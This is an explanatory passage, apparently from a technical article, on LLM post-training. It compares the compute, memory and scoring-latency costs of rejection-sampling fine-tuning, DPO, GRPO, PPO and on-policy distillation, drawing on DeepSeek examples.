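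The DeepSeek team says merging parameters often degrades performance, while the *K2-Horizon* team reports excellent results from careful merging. The two teams used different models and merging techniques. A fair test would combine the same specialists separately by rejection sampling, distillation and merging, using equal compute for each method, and compare the results.

DPO remains common in image generation, although the DeepSeek-V4 and Tencent pipelines don't use it. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports on image generators and finds that developers have settled on following supervised training with a combination of DPO and GRPO.

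### What the methods cost

Generating a response takes about as many arithmetic operations as running it through the model once, and training on it takes about three times as many. The table applies these rough estimates to 64 samples for one prompt, excluding scoring.

| Method | Responses used in training | Passes | Cost (generating one response = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, keeping four responses | 4 | 3 | 64 + 36 = 100 |
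| DPO, one pair | 2 | 1 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| GRPO, eight groups of eight | up to 64 | 1 | up to 64 + 192 = 256 |

The DPO figure includes running the reference policy on both responses. Generation takes more machine time than these counts suggest because the model produces one token at a time. The methods are therefore closer in running time than in the table.

Large RFT and RL runs can use similar numbers of responses. In its first RL stage, the DeepSeek-R1 team generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 updates of 512 responses each. If the second stage kept the same batch sizes, its 1,700 steps used about 870,000 responses, generated in about 106 rounds. The rejection-sampling stage needed at least 600,000 samples to supply its correct reasoning responses, and more if many were wrong.

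The methods differ more in how much memory they need. Once the dataset is ready, RFT needs only the model being trained. DPO also needs the reference policy's probabilities, but the developer can compute them in advance if the preference pairs are fixed. GRPO needs a system that generates and scores responses throughout training, and a reference policy if it uses a KL penalty. PPO usually adds a value model, which estimates future reward. Liu and colleagues say that the memory needed for PPO's models limits the size of the policy a developer can train.

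On-policy distillation requires access to every specialist, so DeepSeek keeps them in shared storage and loads each one when needed. Storing a probability for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position would take too much space, so the system saves the output of each specialist's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities from it during training.

Long responses cause another problem when hardware fails or a more urgent job interrupts the run. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish. If the chance of an interruption were 1% per 1,000 tokens, 99% of 1,000-token responses would finish, compared with 74% of 30,000-token ones. Short responses would become about a third more common relative to long ones, even if they earned no more reward. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token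 as the model generates it and resuming from the last one saved.

Slow scoring delays RL more than RFT. Suppose a set of software tests takes ten minutes, and the developer has enough machines to test every response in a batch at once. Testing the whole dataset for RFT takes ten minutes. Testing takes 50 hours in an RL run with 300 rounds of sampling if each round has to finish before the next begins. The DeepSeek-R1 team made little use of RL on software engineering because scoring was slow. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. For later versions, the team proposed either rejection sampling on software data or letting RL continue while the tests run, which would mean updating on responses from a slightly older policy.
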